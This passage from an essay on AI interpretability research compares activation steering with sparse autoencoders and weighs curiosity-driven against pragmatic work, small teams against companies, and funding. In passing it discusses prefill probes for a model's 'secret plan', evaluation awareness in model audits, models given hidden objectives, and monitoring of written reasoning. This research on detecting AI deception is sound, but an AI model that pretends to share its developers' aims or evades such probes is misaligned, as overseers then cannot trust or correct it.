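Richard Ngo made a more basic objection in a comment on DeepMind's post. He doubted anyone could have identified a practical use for the most important breakthroughs in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. He feared that constant attention to impact drives people away from the curiosity behind such discoveries. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce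 the largest successes and wants part of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for curiosity-driven research, since the many curious people whose work led nowhere are forgotten. Steering and sparse autoencoders don't settle the question either, because both had an intended use almost from the start. Steering was meant to switch a model's goals, and sparse autoencoders were meant to find dangerous concepts inside a model.

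A third group of critics expects simple tools to fail when they matter most. One such tool makes a model continue an answer that begins with words like "My secret plan is". A commenter pointed out that this may work on current models only because they don't expect it, and suggested testing it on models taught to expect it. The later audits of Claude give this concern some support. Steering against evaluation awareness gave less clear results on Mythos 5 than on Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic may have steered Mythos 5 too weakly.

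### The case for ambition

Gao wants to fully understand how neural networks work. He argues that this would make it much easier to choose between explanations of the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to share its developers' aims. He compares the simpler methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger immediately shows the programmer that several of her assumptions were wrong.

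He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time, just as a program fixed by changing settings at random may break again. Researchers who understand why a method works are more likely to know when it will fail.

Gao thinks the field is making measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a model picks the right name to complete a sentence like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team at OpenAI can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because the team trained its own models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao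 acknowledges the difference but guesses that his team can extend the method to existing models.

Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible but writes that "the point of doing research is to make big bets with big payoffs". He also disputes that such research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanations predict, then check whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to improve. But when every method scores zero, a test can't show which is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests, as Gao says. Weak tests misled people about sparse autoencoders.

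One commenter asked what full understanding could mean, since no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter saw little difference between ambitious and pragmatic research if the aim is only to get more reliable answers than simple methods give, but still wanted some ambitious projects. Another thought a project is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Two people who agree about both histories could therefore fund different research if one expects dangerous AI within three years and the other expects it in fifteen.

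The disappointing results for sparse autoencoders are also weak evidence for or against Gao's larger aim, because DeepMind's team thinks the autoencoders' reconstruction error is far too high for them to count as reverse-engineering a network.

Ambitious research does not have to be centrally funded. Gao's best evidence comes from small models, and his next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, the first and smallest of OpenAI's GPT models, which a modest group could attempt. The case for central funding is strongest when the question is about size itself, as it was when Anthropic tried sparse autoencoders on a commercial model. Urgency is another reason for central funding. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* is optimistic that researchers can build the tools to understand leading models before superintelligent ones are in wide use. Goodfire is an interpretability company,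 so it has a commercial interest in this view.

### When small trials mislead

Much of the dispute is about how well a small trial can predict whether an idea will work at full scale. Suppose a funder could pay $500,000 to scale up a method with a 30% chance of working, or first pay $20,000 for a trial. If the trial were always right, the funder would spend $170,000 on average instead of $500,000 and would still scale up the method whenever it would work.

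But suppose the trial rejects half of the methods that would have worked, while still rejecting all the bad ones. Average spending then falls to $95,000, and the chance of getting a working method falls from 30% to 15%. Scaling up at once is the better choice if a working method is worth more than $2.7 million. The figures are invented, but they show why sensible people can disagree. A pragmatist trusts the trial, while an advocate of ambitious research thinks that it often rejects good ideas and that a working method would be worth a great deal.

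A funder who relied on the first trial of each method would have been too optimistic about steering and too pessimistic about sparse autoencoders. Steering looked good on small open models and on the first version of Gemini 1.5, but lost its advantage on the second version. Sparse autoencoders gave unclear results on Conjecture's six-layer model, but within a year other researchers had used them to find readable features in real language models.

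### Shared tools

A compromise is to leave most research to whoever has the ideas and pay centrally for tools that small teams need but can't afford. DeepMind's team supports building infrastructure and datasets once researchers know what is holding them back. Gemma Scope, which supplied the dictionaries for AxBench, is the best example of such a tool in these histories.

Free tools also draw people towards a method, whatever its merits. In *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, said in about 2024 that many of the top teams were concentrating on sparse autoencoders. He found them very promising but said their value had not yet been shown conclusively. Gemma Scope made it easier to test sparse autoencoders, but it also made it easier to keep producing papers about them.

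For this reason, a funder who pays for a shared tool should pay for a shared test at the same time. The labelled texts for a test can be cheap. At AxBench's price of $0.008 per concept, texts for 500 concepts cost about $4, though designing the benchmark took far more work.

Models that researchers have deliberately given a fault, such as a hidden objective, are another useful shared test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found few or no papers on such models from the companies and predicted little change in their incentives. It concluded that progress might be slow without support from governments, charities or universities. Companies sometimes do this work anyway, as Anthropic did with its auditing game in March 2025, but outside funders can probably still add more here than in areas where companies already spend heavily.

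### How many people, and how much money

The available figures are too rough to show which method made better use of its resources. The most detailed come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which estimates staff in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. The last column counts the papers and posts that the review lists as examples.

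| Line of work | Full-time equivalents | Works listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (mainly sparse autoencoders) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Activation engineering | 20–100 | 15 |
| Monitoring concepts (largely probes) | 50–100 | 11 |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |

By these estimates, between half and five times as many people worked on sparse autoencoders as on activation steering. Both groups were small compared with the more than 500 people who, by the review's estimate, worked on ordinary training to make models behave well.

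The reviewers used only public information, weren't specialists in most of the subjects, and spent about two hours on each entry. Some estimates seem to have been copied from one entry to another, since pragmatic interpretability and the separate category "other interpretability" have the same range and the same ten names, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Arb Research also isn't a complete outsider, because Juan Vazquez, a co-author of the ActAdd paper, worked there.

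The counts of papers are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is included in the total for sparse coding, although it mostly reports failures. OpenAI's study of persona features depended on a sparse autoencoder, but it is listed under four other headings and left out of that total. A more careful count of research at AI companies also needed correcting, because a bug in its code had left out relevant papers.

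The 2025 review appeared nine months after DeepMind's team had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, so its figures may understate how many people worked on them at the peak.

There is even less information about funding. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition, says that tracking funding "proves to be hard". The 2025 edition names funders but seldom gives amounts. It lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly". It puts funding for emergent misalignment at over $1 million, and mentions a $40 million call for proposals from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy that covered 21 research areas. That averages just under $2 million per area, though nothing suggests that the money was split equally. For the two methods, the best available figure is still the rough estimate of $500,000 for Gemma Scope's computing, which excludes salaries.

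### What two cases can prove

Even perfect figures wouldn't show which route is better, because the cost of each method limited the choice of route. Small teams, for example, could not have built Gemma Scope.

Some people also worked on both routes, including Monte MacDiarmid and Hoagy Cunningham. Joshua Engels co-led the critical study of SAE probing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is now the second author of DeepMind's pragmatic vision. Sharkey and colleagues included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, small non-profits and several universities.

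The two methods also shared funders. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the original steering post, and Arb Research lists the fund among the supporters of sparse coding. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, funds both methods and paid for the review. The contrast between small teams and large companies is therefore partly a contrast between the same people and donors at different times.

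Work on each method drew on the other. Golden Gate Claude was activation steering with a direction from an SAE's dictionary, and AxBench tested steering vectors on concepts that came from SAE labels. Arb Research lists *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* under activation engineering. When a combination of the two methods is useful, any split of the credit between them is largely arbitrary.

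These two cases were also chosen from ideas that became well known, so comparing them can't show how often small teams and companies succeed or how much they spend per success. Suppose small teams tried 100 ideas at $20,000 each and two became famous, while companies tried five at $5 million each and one did. The companies' success rate would be 20% and the small teams' only 2%, but the companies would have spent $25 million for each famous idea and the small teams $1 million.

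A better study would take every technical proposal that appeared on the alignment forums in, say, May 2023 and follow each one for three years. Reviews of the field can't replace such a study. Arb Research tries to track ideas that didn't work out, but admits that it mostly captures work that is already easy to write papers about.

Nobody knows how sparse autoencoders would have developed without the companies' computing power. Small dictionaries would certainly have existed, but dictionaries for every layer, or for a model like Claude, would probably have come much later. The disappointing comparisons with linear probes might also have come later, or they might have come sooner, because researchers with fewer dictionaries to build would have had more reason to ask what the dictionaries were useful for.

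Two cases can still disprove a general rule. Sparse autoencoder research had a large budget, and steering research had open code and cheap experiments, but neither method was tested early against strong baselines.

### Two cases worth adding

The most useful additions would separate the cost of a method from the kind of group that develops it.

| | Mostly small teams | Mostly large companies |
|---|---|---|
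| Cheap to start | Activation steering | Monitoring written reasoning |
| Expensive to scale | Parameter decomposition | Sparse autoencoders |

Parameter decomposition breaks a model's weights into simpler parts, whereas a sparse autoencoder breaks up its activations. It makes a good comparison because the general aim is much the same and two of its main developers, Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, were among the three people who proposed sparse autoencoders for language models in 2022. But no large company has adopted it on the scale of Anthropic's dictionaries. If it reaches models of useful size without that support, sparse autoencoders might have done so too. If it stays confined to small models until a company takes it up, computing power was probably decisive. The comparison is imperfect because the developers of parameter decomposition already know what went wrong with sparse autoencoders,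 so they may test against baselines sooner.

Monitoring written reasoning means having a person or another model read what a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. It needs no dictionary and little preparation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fund it, although smaller groups also work on it. This case would test whether large companies compare an easily set-up method with alternatives sooner than small teams did with steering. If they also took more than a year, the delay probably had more to do with researchers' habits than with who funded the work.
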